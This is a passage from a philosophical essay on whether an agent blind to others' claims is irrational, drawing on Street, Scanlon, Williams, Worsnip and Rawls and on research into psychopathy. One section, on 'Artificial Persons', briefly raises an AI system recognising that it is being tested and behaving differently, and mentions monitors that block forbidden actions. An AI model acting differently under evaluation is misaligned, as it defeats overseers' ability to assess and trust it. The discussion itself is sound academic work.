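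Street's theory implies that this Caligula has a reason to torture people. As Hopster (2017) explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Street thinks a person has a reason if the judgment that they have it survives scrutiny in light of the facts and everything else they value. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. A diner may think she has a reason to order bluefin tuna because she doesn't know that the species is endangered. Or she may know this, and disapprove of eating endangered species, but not make the connection when she orders. If she wants to be imaginative about her choices, she can also go wrong by never considering that there might be a reason to avoid tuna. The example stipulates that Caligula makes none of these mistakes, though other people may still have excellent reasons to stop him.

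Gibbard denies that Caligula has any such reason, and the philosopher Michael Bratman thinks ordinary opinion supports Gibbard. Hopster is less sure. He cites experiments in which people tended to say that one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken when both sides came from their own culture, but were less inclined to say so when one side came from a very different way of life or from outer space. Street thinks an eccentric, if we imagined it accurately, would resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet", so people might not regard it as mistaken. But Hopster admits that nobody had tested cases like Caligula's directly. Also, someone who thinks Caligula is morally mistaken need not think he reasons badly.

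Hopster also suggests that the most extreme eccentrics may not count as moral agents. He takes a moral judgment to be more objective the more varied the outlooks from which it follows, so if someone like Caligula did count, his outlook would make the judgment that torture is wrong less objective. But if we may exclude an outlook just because it rejects a judgment, any judgment will count as fully objective. Excluding the claim-blind agent in this way would not show whether it was missing anything.

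The claim-blind agent is in one respect a better test case than Caligula, because it resents nothing. An emperor who resents plots against him is making claims on the plotters, and a repaired version of Darwall's argument for equal dignity might show that he contradicts himself. That argument would not apply to an agent without resentment.

The agent could still be mistaken by its own standards, as the diner was. If it wants to find every kind of reason there is, it should ask whether claims might be reasons. But it can ask this seriously and decide that they are not. On Street's theory, it would be wrong only if its own values, together with the facts, implied that claims are reasons. An agent that values only good outcomes seems to have no such values.

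### Is coherence too cheap?

If even Caligula's outlook can be coherent, coherence doesn't seem enough to show that anyone is reasoning well, including the claim-blind agent. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, discusses imaginary aliens who think that pain is good in itself. He thinks their view is wrong in substance but finds nothing wrong with its structure.

The same problem arises for beliefs. A man might expect the future to be unlike the past, so that every sunrise made him more confident that the sun would not rise tomorrow. If we objected that this reasoning had always failed, he could answer that it should therefore work next time. He could be perfectly consistent, but nobody would trust his forecasts. Chappell suggests that a rational mind has to get some substantive matters right, such as learning from experience and recognizing that pain is bad.

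If someone defends the claim-blind agent by pointing out that it learns from experience extremely well, they are no longer relying on coherence alone. They have added a substantive standard, and they need to explain why it includes learning from experience but not heeding claims. They might say that an agent needs to learn from experience whatever it wants, but needs to heed claims only if it wants certain things. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, although Chappell would draw it elsewhere.

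Street answers that we aren't entitled to appeal to substantive standards that hold regardless of what anyone values. If such standards existed, countless outlooks would be coherent but very few would be correct. We can't show that ours is correct without relying on our own values, and Caligula can rely on his in the same way. Street compares us to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. Street concludes that we should stop believing that the truth about what matters is independent of what we value.

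Chappell replies that we give every lottery ticket the same odds because a random draw picks the winner. No draw decided whether pain is bad, so we need not think pain is as likely to be good as bad. If Street insisted that reason requires us to give all the outlooks equal odds anyway, she would be relying on a substantive standard that holds whatever we value, and she denies that any exist. Chappell also borrows an analogy from Parfit, in which a despot orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. They can't, but the clock may still be right.

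This seems a good defense of the belief that pain is bad. We can defend our belief in claims the same way, since we can trust our judgment that a creditor is entitled to his money without first convincing the claim-blind agent. But the agent can equally use this defense to trust its own judgment that the creditor isn't entitled to it. Our belief in claims is also less secure than our belief about pain, because almost nobody doubts that agony is bad, while Rowland and Lerm doubt that second-personal reasons exist.

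Neither Street nor Chappell gives us grounds to call the agent incoherent. If Street is right, the agent need not be making any mistake, while if Chappell is right, it may be making a substantive one. Whether such a mistake would make it irrational depends partly on how broadly we use the word.

### Promises, trust and shared work

Someone might still suspect that an agent that never recognizes claims would become incoherent once it tried to live among people who do. Promising is an obvious test case. The agent keeps its word to the miller while the trade continues, but it seems unable to give its word about a single swap, because everyone knows it will do better by cheating.

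There may be a way round this. Suppose the miller can tell in advance what the agent will do, and will be honest only if the agent will be too. An honest agent then gets 3 units and a cheat gets 1, so the agent has reason to make itself into something that keeps its word. But once the flour arrives, it could get 5 by thinning the honey. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it would be rational to keep one's word in such cases, even though breaking it would get one more. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, disputes Gauthier's claim that reason requires us to act morally even when we know that it will be worse for us. He thinks it can be rational to give oneself a disposition that it is irrational to act on.

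Whoever is right about that, an agent that changed itself in this way would deliver good honey even if nobody could punish it for cheating. It could also release the miller from his side of the bargain, or accept his refusal if he decided he didn't want the honey. But it could not intend to give him a claim to the honey, because it doesn't think claims exist. On Darwall's account, the miller could hardly hold it to a promise either, since he can hold only a competent person to a demand, so its promise, though reliable, would bind it no more than a toddler's promise binds the toddler.

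Trust is similar. If my train is late, I am only inconvenienced, but if a friend who said she would drive me doesn't turn up, I feel that she has let me down. The claim-blind agent can rely on its friends only as I rely on the train. It can estimate very accurately who will turn up, and may even enjoy their company, but it can't feel let down by them. Friends who know what it is like would be unwise to trust it with anything it could profitably keep.

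An agent that can't recognize claims loses out in trade. Two such traders who meet only once and can't tell what the other will do get 1 unit each, while two people who recognize each other's claims and act on them get 3 each. The agent can make up some of the difference with deposits, inspectors and written contracts, but these cost money. It can see exactly what it is losing and wish things were otherwise, but being unable to get something it wants doesn't make it incoherent.

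Whether the agent can share a project depends on what sharing involves. Bratman thinks two people can act together if each intends that they do it, their plans fit together, and each is ready to help the other. A claim-blind agent could carry a piano upstairs with somebody in this way. It would take the heavier end if that got the piano up sooner, and it would warn its partner about a loose step. Margaret Gilbert thinks even going for a walk together requires more. In her view, if one walker strides off ahead without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke him. If Gilbert is right, the agent can only walk alongside people, because it cannot recognize that entitlement, though they may not notice this until it walks off without them.

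An agent that saw no claims could not have companionship of Gilbert's kind, even if it wanted that companionship for its own sake. Wanting it would not by itself be incoherent, just as a short man is not incoherent for wanting to be tall. But suppose the agent could learn to recognize claims, and wanted this companionship more than anything it would lose by learning. If it still refused to learn, it would be failing to take the means to its own end, which is incoherent by anyone's standards. An agent that had never wanted such companionship could refuse without inconsistency.

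## In which senses of "rational" is blindness to claims a failing?

An agent that stays on your foot because it sees no force in your protest is harder to judge than one that refuses to take the means to its own ends, partly because philosophers use "irrational" for different faults. Philippa Foot, in a 1972 paper, used it for people who defeat their own purposes, and T. M. Scanlon uses it for people who go against their own judgment. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, also uses it for people who fail to respond to reasons they have, even if they are consistent. Korsgaard and Smith look for standards that apply to all agents.

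| Standard | What it demands | Defended by | Does the claim-blind agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Consistent beliefs and plans, and taking the means to one's ends | Foot | It can |
| One's own judgment | Doing what one thinks one has most reason to do | Scanlon | It can, since it never thinks that a claim is a reason |
| Response to reasons | Recognizing the reasons one has and acting on them | Worsnip | Not if claims give it reasons |
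| Agency | Whatever acting at all requires | Korsgaard, Smith | Not on Korsgaard's account; on Smith's it could |

### Going against one's own judgment

Suppose a woman has the cash to repay a friend's loan today but spends it on a coat, even as she thinks she ought to repay her friend. On Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), she is irrational because she isn't doing what she herself thinks she has most reason to do. A claim-blind borrower who buys the same coat is not irrational in this sense, since it sees no reason in the friend's claim. It might even be irrational for it to repay the loan if it judged the coat to be the better use of the money, because it would be going against its own judgment.

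Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, quotes Scanlon's description of an ideally rational person, who comes to have an attitude whenever she judges that there is sufficient reason for it. Her judgment about the reasons could be wrong. Scanlon thinks there are truths about what we have reason to do, so he can still say that the claim-blind borrower has missed a reason, but he regards that as a different fault from irrationality.

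Darwall himself warned that coherent attitudes don't guarantee good reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If Jo doesn't intend to use a cleaver, Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but it hardly follows that Jo has a good reason to use one. Similarly, even if a claim-blind agent pursues its ends very efficiently, that doesn't show that it is doing what it has reason to do.

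Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* explains that the philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks a rational agent must be more than efficient. It must also be able to ask whether its desires give it reasons, and to control itself in light of the answer. The naive practical reasoner can do both, as when it gives up pruning the orchard for the sake of the moth. Kennett's requirement would exclude a creature that acted on every impulse, but not one that reflects carefully and recognizes only one kind of reason.

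### Cruel but not irrational

Scanlon allows that people can have reasons that nothing they care about would lead them to accept. Bernard Williams doubted this. In "Internal and External Reasons", he discussed Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character who hates everything about military life but whose family insists that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. His family may still say that he has a reason to enlist, but Williams thought that such statements are either false or a misleading way of saying something else.

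On Williams's view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think he has a reason to drink what is in his glass, but he has none if it is petrol. Sound deliberation would correct his mistake, and it can also involve imagining what an option would be like. But deliberation must start from something the person already cares about.

According to Williams, a claim-blind agent standing on your foot has no reason to get off if it deliberates soundly and still finds nothing that motivates it to. We may still call it cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be nicer if it were different. Williams suspected that people who insist such an agent has a reason anyway really want to accuse it of irrationality, and he called this "bluff".

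Scanlon replies that when we call a man inconsiderate, we are already saying that he failed to respond to something he had reason to consider. The example of the parents with the broccoli helps support his point. They are neither cruel nor selfish, and they have considered their daughter's interests at great length. We might call them disrespectful, but it is hard to explain what is disrespectful about them without mentioning the claim they missed.

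Worsnip thinks Williams relies on two meanings of "irrational". Williams reasons that if people had reasons unconnected with anything they cared about, it would be irrational to ignore those reasons. Since a cruel man need not be irrational, he concludes that there are no such reasons. But the first step is plausible only if being irrational means failing to respond to reasons, while the second is obvious only if it means being incoherent. Worsnip finds the same mistake in Foot's argument that moral rules have no better claim than rules of etiquette to give everyone reasons.

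Williams also had a more complicated argument, which starts from the idea that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. If Owen's reason to enlist doesn't depend on what he cares about, it can explain his enlisting only if he comes to believe he has it and this belief moves him. Williams, following Hume, thought that deliberation couldn't produce a new motive without drawing on an old one. Worsnip replies that deliberating well may include responding to reasons that don't depend on one's old motives. Anyone who denies this at the outset is assuming that there are no such reasons.

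Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as deliberating well. Many philosophers hold that an agent has a reason to do whatever it would want to do in some improved condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals for that condition. For Williams, the agent must deliberate faultlessly from its existing motives. Darwall's 1983 book required a vivid awareness of everything relevant, and John McDowell requires ideal virtue. The claim-blind agent might picture your annoyance in perfect detail and stay where it is, but if it were ideally virtuous, it would presumably move. McDowell, unlike Williams, can therefore say that it has a reason to move, even if the two agree about everything that goes on in its mind.

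Many people find it natural to say that such an agent isn't irrational, but an example from Worsnip suggests that this intuition gives Williams little support. Ben badly wants to avoid doing wrong. He knows that eating meat contributes to the suffering of animals, but he believes, without good grounds, that their suffering matters very little. If eating meat is in fact wrong, it seems just as natural to say that Ben isn't irrational when he eats it. Yet even Williams should agree that Ben has a reason not to eat meat, because Ben wants to avoid wrongdoing. Perhaps we hesitate to call Ben irrational only because he is consistent. The same may be true of the claim-blind agent, and in that case our hesitation is weak evidence about what reasons it has.

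### The flat-earther

Irrationality is hard to limit to incoherence when we turn from action to belief. Worsnip describes a man who believes that the earth is flat and that the scientists who deny it are part of a conspiracy. His beliefs may be consistent, but most epistemologists would call him irrational because he has overwhelming evidence that he is wrong. Fogal also gives an example from action, saying that it would be irrational to spend one's life memorizing telephone numbers. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality, coherence and "reasonableness", where being reasonable means responding to one's reasons.

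If claims are reasons, the claim-blind agent resembles the flat-earther. It hears you say "get off" and knows whose foot it is standing on, but it doesn't recognize these facts as a reason to move. In an example of John Broome's, Lois eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. Nobody would call her irrational, since she lacks a crucial fact, but the agent already has the facts it needs. Worsnip would excuse someone whom misleading evidence had led astray about morality, but not someone who was simply insensitive to it.

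Anyone can overlook a single claim when tired or distracted, but an agent that overlooks all of them lacks part of the ability to recognize reasons. If that ability is part of reason, as Worsnip's view implies, then this lack is a defect of reason, even if the agent's beliefs and desires are all consistent with one another. Darwall has this kind of fault in mind when he says that the agent fails to appreciate reasons the rest of us can validate.

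Some philosophers who share Worsnip's starting point would not call the agent irrational. Errol Lord thinks rationality requires us to respond only to reasons we possess, and that we possess a reason only if we know how to use it. Knowing how takes at least some disposition to do what the reason supports, which the claim-blind agent lacks. Worsnip objects that the flat-earther has no disposition to believe scientists either, so Lord would have to excuse him too. It would also be odd if people could avoid being irrational by becoming completely insensitive to their reasons.

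Benjamin Kiesewetter calls an attitude irrational only if no possible situation could give someone adequate reason to have it. It would be right to keep standing on someone's foot if moving would set off a bomb, so on his view the intention to stay there isn't irrational even when there is no bomb. Worsnip replies that the intention to start a nuclear war wouldn't be irrational either, because we can imagine a situation in which a war would do more good than harm. Meanwhile, if morality always required us to maximize happiness and overrode everything else, it would be irrational on this view to put a relative's happiness ahead of a stranger's slightly greater happiness, since no situation could justify that.

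These are good objections, but the flat-earther has an ability he fails to use. He believes what strangers tell him about train times, so he can learn from testimony, yet he doesn't when scientists talk about the earth. The claim-blind agent never had the ability to recognize claims. If Darwall is right that claims apply only to those competent to accept them, the agent may already be responding to every reason it has. Worsnip's standard therefore supports a charge of irrationality only if claims bind even those who can't recognize them.

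### From flossing to humanity

The agent would also be irrational if valuing anything coherently required valuing other people. Julia Markovits argues that it does in *Moral Reason* (2014), and Worsnip goes through her example of a person who values flossing. Markovits thinks it would be incoherent to value flossing without valuing healthy teeth, or healthy teeth without valuing freedom from pain or a longer life. These matter to the person only if she values herself, and she can't coherently value herself without valuing humanity. If every chain of this kind leads to valuing humanity, any agent that has aims but doesn't value humanity is incoherent.

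Worsnip answers that we should be able to spot incoherence without first deciding what is worth doing. People who disagree about taxation can agree that it is incoherent to think all taxes are illegitimate but sales taxes are legitimate. But valuing flossing and not healthy teeth seems strange only because we assume that flossing has no other point. A man who valued flossing for its own sake would be very odd but would not be contradicting himself. A claim-blind agent could likewise want an orchard to flourish because it thinks flourishing orchards are good, without tracing their value back to itself or anyone else.

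Smith's paper sketches an argument that applies the idea of working properly to beliefs and desires. A heart ought to pump blood because that is what a heart does when it works properly. Similarly, if an agent's beliefs and desires could work perfectly only when it wanted to leave others free to govern themselves, every agent would have a reason to do so. Smith draws on Kant to argue for this condition, but he says the argument fails as it stands. Even if each agent that can govern itself could succeed in doing so, it doesn't follow that they could all succeed together. For example, if a woman's only desire is to stop some man from governing himself, she can govern herself successfully only if he fails.

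### Color-blind, or without a taste?

People who think the agent is merely different may compare it to someone who doesn't want a certain flavor of ice cream. Smith uses this kind of desire to show how permissive reason can be, since you can have it, lack it or lose it without making a mistake. People who think the agent is missing something may instead compare it to a color-blind man who can't tell red berries from green ones. He misses a difference that would be there even if nobody could see it.

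Which comparison is better depends on whether claims would exist even if people had no practice of making them. If they would, then people were entitled to be left alone before anyone thought of demanding it. A society that never thought of demanding it would be overlooking that entitlement, and so would the claim-blind agent.

But perhaps claims exist only because people make and honor them, just as a soccer player can be offside only because people play soccer. In that case the agent can learn everything about them. It would still be missing something if the rules of the practice gave it a reason to obey, but a practice doesn't automatically give reasons to outsiders. Foot's example was the rule of etiquette that people should answer third-person invitations in the third person. The rule applies even to people who don't care about etiquette, but they may have no reason to follow it. If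 claims are like this, an agent that ignores them is more like someone who lacks a taste.

Some claims clearly depend on practices, as a creditor's claims depend on lending and a sergeant's on there being an army. Darwall can accept this as long as the basic authority behind these claims, which people have over themselves and one another, does not also depend on a practice. Your demand that someone get off your foot is a better test of his view than a sergeant's demand for push-ups, because it seems to depend much less on an institution.

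Even if claims are as independent of us as the difference between ripe and unripe berries, failing to recognize them need not be a defect. Dogs see about the same range of colors as a man with red-green color-blindness, but this isn't a defect in dogs, because they normally see that way. The man does have a defect, but it is in his eyes and not his reasoning, since he can still work out which berries are ripe if a friend tells him their colors.

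Someone who thinks the agent is irrational can answer that color-blindness is a defect of sight because human sight is partly for seeing colors. Similarly, reason is for recognizing reasons in any creature that has it, so it works badly if it misses a whole class of them. This seems to me the most promising argument for calling the agent irrational. But bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't, and we don't usually call our own eyes defective. There may also be reasons that no human can recognize. If so, our own grasp of reasons is incomplete too, and we would need to explain why the agent's is so much worse that we should call it irrational.

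### Rational but unreasonable

The everyday distinction between "rational" and "reasonable" seems to suit the agent very well. If a landlord owns the only empty flat in town and asks for three times the usual rent, a tenant might call the offer perfectly rational but unreasonable. Rawls (2005) develops this contrast in *Political Liberalism*. Rational agents choose ends and pursue them intelligently, while reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, provided that others do the same.

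Rawls points out that rational agents need not be selfish, since they may be devoted to other people or to a cause. He thinks that merely rational agents lack the form of moral sensibility that leads people to want fair cooperation for its own sake. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) quotes his remark that such agents "fail to recognize the independent validity of the claims of others", which very nearly describes the claim-blind agent.

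Rawls's distinction between the rational and the reasonable does not settle the dispute, although it seems to satisfy both sides by allowing that a fully rational agent can have a serious failing. One side can still say that an unreasonable agent ignores reasons it has, and the other that it merely lacks a sensibility we have and value. Rawls does not try to derive the reasonable from the rational, so he offers a merely rational agent no argument from its own ends to fair dealing.

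The word "reasonable" can also mislead, because Fogal and Worsnip use it for anyone who responds properly to the reasons they have. In that sense, the flat-earther is unreasonable even if he is fair to everyone. The landlord is unreasonable in Rawls's sense, but we would need a further argument to show that he is ignoring a reason he has.

So Rawls mostly renames the dispute. He wanted a conception of justice that people could accept whatever their philosophy, so he avoided questions that divide philosophers, including this one. For that purpose, it may be enough to know that merely rational agents, even benevolent ones, can't be relied on to keep to fair terms.

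### The two moral powers in a machine

In *Artificial Persons* (July 2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply Rawls's ideas to AI. Rawls attributes two "moral powers" to citizens. The capacity for a sense of justice makes them reasonable, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good makes them rational. He holds that anyone who has both to the necessary degree is a full and equal member of society in matters of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On their view, an AI system that felt nothing could be a person in Rawls's political sense, with the standing to make claims of its own.

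They don't think current systems have the two powers, or that the powers will emerge as models improve. Developers would probably have to build them in. Developers would also have to give the system memory and stable commitments, because Rawls thinks of people as exercising these powers over a whole life.

If developers succeeded, we could exclude such systems by making sentience a condition of personhood, or give up Rawls's conception of the person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to accept the systems as persons. But they don't think artificial persons should simply receive the same rights and duties as human ones, because the two would need different things to survive and would cooperate for different reasons. People would have to work out afresh what the members of such a mixed society owed one another.

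The sense of justice is the power that a claim-blind agent lacks. Rawls requires citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being without feelings could meet this requirement, because Rawls was worried about people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, like hostile states observing a truce. He needed citizens whose commitment would survive a change in the balance of power. Researchers could test an AI system for this by simulating the same vote with the system in the majority and then in the minority, and checking whether it kept to the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that the system might realize it was being tested and behave differently, but researchers could also look inside the model for signs that the principles were guiding its choice.

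A claim-blind agent could pass the voting test. The man who scrupulously avoids stepping on feet, but answers to nobody for it, follows his rule however much he must give up to do so. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a monitor that blocks forbidden actions could help give an AI system the commitment it needs. But a fence also reliably keeps a dog off the neighbor's lawn, without the dog recognizing the neighbor's claim to it. If merely rational agents fail to recognize the validity of other people's claims, making them reliable does not give them everything they lack.

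Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that we can't see people's motives either. They cite Kant, who thought that nobody could be certain of having acted from duty, even in their own case. This is a fair reply to someone who demands proof from machines and not from people. But we can be unsure whether a person respects our claims or only follows a rule, and still think that the two are different.

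A claim-blind AI system could have at most the second moral power. It might have a view of its own good and plans that other people could help or hinder, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that having such ends makes someone fit to receive a justification. But it could not see why it owed anyone a justification in return, so by Rawls's test it would not be a person, however well it reasoned about everything else.

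## What does psychopathy show about reasoning without claims?

The claim-blind agent discussed so far is imaginary. As a human example, philosophers most often cite the psychopath, who supposedly reasons as clearly as anyone but gives no weight to what other people may demand of him. If that picture is accurate, a person can reason well without being able to recognize claims. But if psychopaths also manage their own affairs badly, their disregard for others might be one symptom of a wider failure of reason.

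Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines a lack of empathy and remorse with lying, impulsiveness and disregard for rules. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare developed. They interview the person, study his record, and score each of twenty traits 0, 1 or 2. According to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4, and a diagnosis requires 30. Psychopaths make up less than one percent of the population, and most are men. They typically do at least as well as other people on intelligence tests.

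Psychopaths can also talk fluently about morality, which makes it hard to know what they understand. One man told an interviewer how he had kidnapped and raped a woman and slit her throat, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, compared a patient named Frank to a color-blind man. Cleckley wrote that Frank could "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" but had no way to realize that he didn't (quoted by Ramirez in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*). Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a person can't pass just by talking fluently.

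### Punches and pajamas

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children can tell moral rules from conventions. A child hears about a pupil who hits a classmate and a pupil who wears pajamas to school. Most children think both pupils did something wrong. But they say that if the teacher allowed both, hitting would still be wrong because it hurts, while wearing pajamas would be fine. Most children draw this distinction by age four, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains.

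In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported giving a version of this test to twenty incarcerated offenders of normal intelligence, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The ten who were not psychopaths answered much as other adults do, while the ten psychopaths responded to both kinds of transgression in the same way. Two years later Blair reported similar results for children with psychopathic tendencies.

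Neil Levy once inferred that, to psychopaths, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. But the psychopaths Blair studied made the opposite error, as Levy later discussed in *Psychopaths and Blame* (2014). They treated every rule as one that no authority could lift, so wearing pajamas to school would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. These prisoners may have wanted to make a good impression and thought it safest to condemn everything.

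Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice version of the test to discourage answers of that kind. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, a man's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, though IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This doesn't prove that psychopaths can, but the study had more than five times as many offenders as Blair's, and its test was harder to fake.

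The test may also measure something other than moral understanding. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites an experiment in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional transgressions for how serious they seemed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary children did not distinguish the matched transgressions in the usual way. Blair's version of the test relied heavily on judgments of seriousness.

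A more basic difficulty is that a claim-blind agent could get a perfect score on Turiel's test. Hitting hurts whether or not the teacher allows it, and wearing pajamas hurts nobody, so an agent that thinks only about outcomes can sort the two correctly. A claim is distinctive because the person who has it can waive it. Levy points out that boxers waive their right not to be punched, although the rule against punching people is clearly a moral one. Turiel's test measures whether subjects think the teacher could permit the punch, but not whether they think the classmate being punched could.

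A better test might use a borrowed ladder that is due back on Saturday. Researchers could ask prisoners whether the borrower may keep it longer if the owner says so, if a neighbor says so, or if nobody says so but the owner clearly has no use for it. People who understand claims will think that only the owner can release the borrower from the deadline. Someone who thinks only about outcomes will see little wrong with keeping the ladder when the owner has no use for it. A prisoner who cannot recognize claims could still learn the right answers, as an anthropologist learns a taboo, but wrong answers would provide evidence that Turiel's test cannot.

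### A small difference in judgment

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) still appears to be the largest meta-analysis of psychopathy and moral judgment. It combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants and covered two kinds of test, but not Turiel's. In *sacrificial dilemmas*, people decide, for example, whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. In tests of *moral reasoning*, they typically rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife. Appeals to human rights score higher than appeals to self-interest.

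In the table, a positive correlation means that more psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice someone, or gave less advanced reasons.

| | Samples | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests together | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 11 | 0.10 |
| Published studies only | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies only | 7 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in psychopathy account for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The result for moral reasoning could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.11), although it is described as significant in the paper's abstract. Since the correlation was close to zero in the unpublished studies, even the overall figure may be too high. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.41 to 0.67, so in some of them the more psychopathic people did better.

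These figures are hard to apply to diagnosed psychopaths, because most participants were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires. Only two of the studies of sacrificial dilemmas used the current version of Hare's checklist. They included 80 offenders in total and found correlations of 0.02 and 0.33.

The naive practical reasoner would push the man off the footbridge, because one death is better than five. If psychopaths are slightly more willing to push him, they may look like naive reasoners, and Marshall and colleagues remark that by some definitions their choices are more rational than other people's. But a person might push the man out of concern for the five, or because he doesn't much mind killing the one. A naive reasoner would be fully sensitive to consequences. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research that tries to separate such motives, reports that more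 psychopathic people are less sensitive to moral norms and, in some studies, to consequences as well.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, asked 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 others to judge accidental harms, attempted harms, intentional harms and neutral acts. The groups differed only over the accidents, which the psychopaths found more permissible than the others did. If a cook unknowingly serves spoiled fish, people may judge him harshly partly because a guest is now ill. The psychopaths may have judged accidents more leniently because the victims' injuries troubled them less.

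In a second analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at which moral concerns people consider relevant. More psychopathic people tended to give less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). So psychopaths are a poor match for the parents with the broccoli, who care about their daughter's welfare and miss only her claim. A psychopath standing on your foot might ignore you whether you whimpered or protested. If he sees no reason to move in either your welfare or your claim, his case can't easily show what follows from failing to recognize claims alone.

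### Knowing the rules

Some researchers think that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Maaike Cima and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) similarly found that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were readier to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no readier to say that it was acceptable. A person like this recognizes claims but, like Hume's sensible knave, isn't moved by them.

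In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this gives psychopaths too much credit. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a rapid priming task to test whether words such as "murder" automatically prompted negative responses. They did in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although unpleasant things unrelated to morality affected them normally. The responses came in under a second, so the prisoners could hardly have faked them. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

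This is good evidence that moral words affect psychopaths differently. But someone can lack a reaction to a word and still understand the reasons connected with it. An experienced surgeon, for example, may feel nothing at the word "blood" and still know why a patient mustn't lose too much of it. Conversely, a claim-blind agent that hated death might recoil from the word "murder" as strongly as anyone, without thinking that the victim had any authority over the killer.

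### A failure of understanding or of motivation?

Gary Watson, who criticized Darwall's argument for equal dignity, describes psychopaths much as Darwall does. In *The Trouble with Psychopaths* (2011), he argued that they cannot see other people's interests as making valid claims on them, and so cannot take part in making and answering moral demands. He could still think that a psychopath's cruelty was the psychopath's own because, as Ramirez explains, Watson distinguishes attributing an act to someone from holding that person accountable for it.

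Shoemaker also thinks psychopaths can't take up moral demands, and he explains this by a lack of feeling. Finlay (2011) reports in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that Shoemaker believes a psychopath can work out what other people feel but doesn't feel it with them. Shoemaker thinks this is enough to make the psychopath insensitive to second-personal reasons. Following Darwall, he also ties moral responsibility to the capacity to accept such reasons and act on them.

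Finlay asks what it means to be insensitive to a reason. A psychopath might be unaware of the reason, or he might be aware of it and unmoved. If he fully understands other people's feelings, it is hard to see how he could be unaware of reasons that rest on them. A lack of shared feeling would explain why those reasons don't move him, but not why Blair's psychopaths gave the wrong answers, or why they often justified the right ones by appealing only to "the rules".

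One might reply that recognizing a reason means being moved by it, so someone who is unmoved has not recognized it. Finlay thinks this reply would work only if psychopaths answered moral questions from their own point of view. They obviously don't, because they say that people should keep the rules but give the rules no weight when deciding what to do. They must be trying to report what ordinary people think. They should be good at this if they understand ordinary people's feelings, and they aren't, so Finlay concludes that they probably don't understand them.

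Some evidence supports him. Wonderly quotes a rapist who admitted that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, since he had been scared himself "and it wasn't unpleasant". In a small study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found that psychopathy was more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about injuring them. Participants also predicted how they would feel if someone said the frightening things to them, and these predictions helped explain the link.

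But Finlay, like Shoemaker, assumed that psychopaths give abnormal answers, though he noted that others had challenged this. If Aharoni and colleagues are right that psychopaths sort moral from conventional wrongs about as well as other prisoners, there are few errors for poor understanding to explain. Psychopaths could then be reporting quite accurately what ordinary people think, as Shoemaker's account would lead us to expect.

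Later research hasn't settled how well psychopaths understand feelings. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a February 2025 meta-analysis of eleven studies, found a correlation of −0.23 between psychopathy and understanding what others feel. This link is modest and may not concern the traits that matter most here. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, the interpersonal and emotional traits, such as lack of remorse, were associated with less concern for other people, while the antisocial traits were associated with less of a tendency to see things from other people's point of view.

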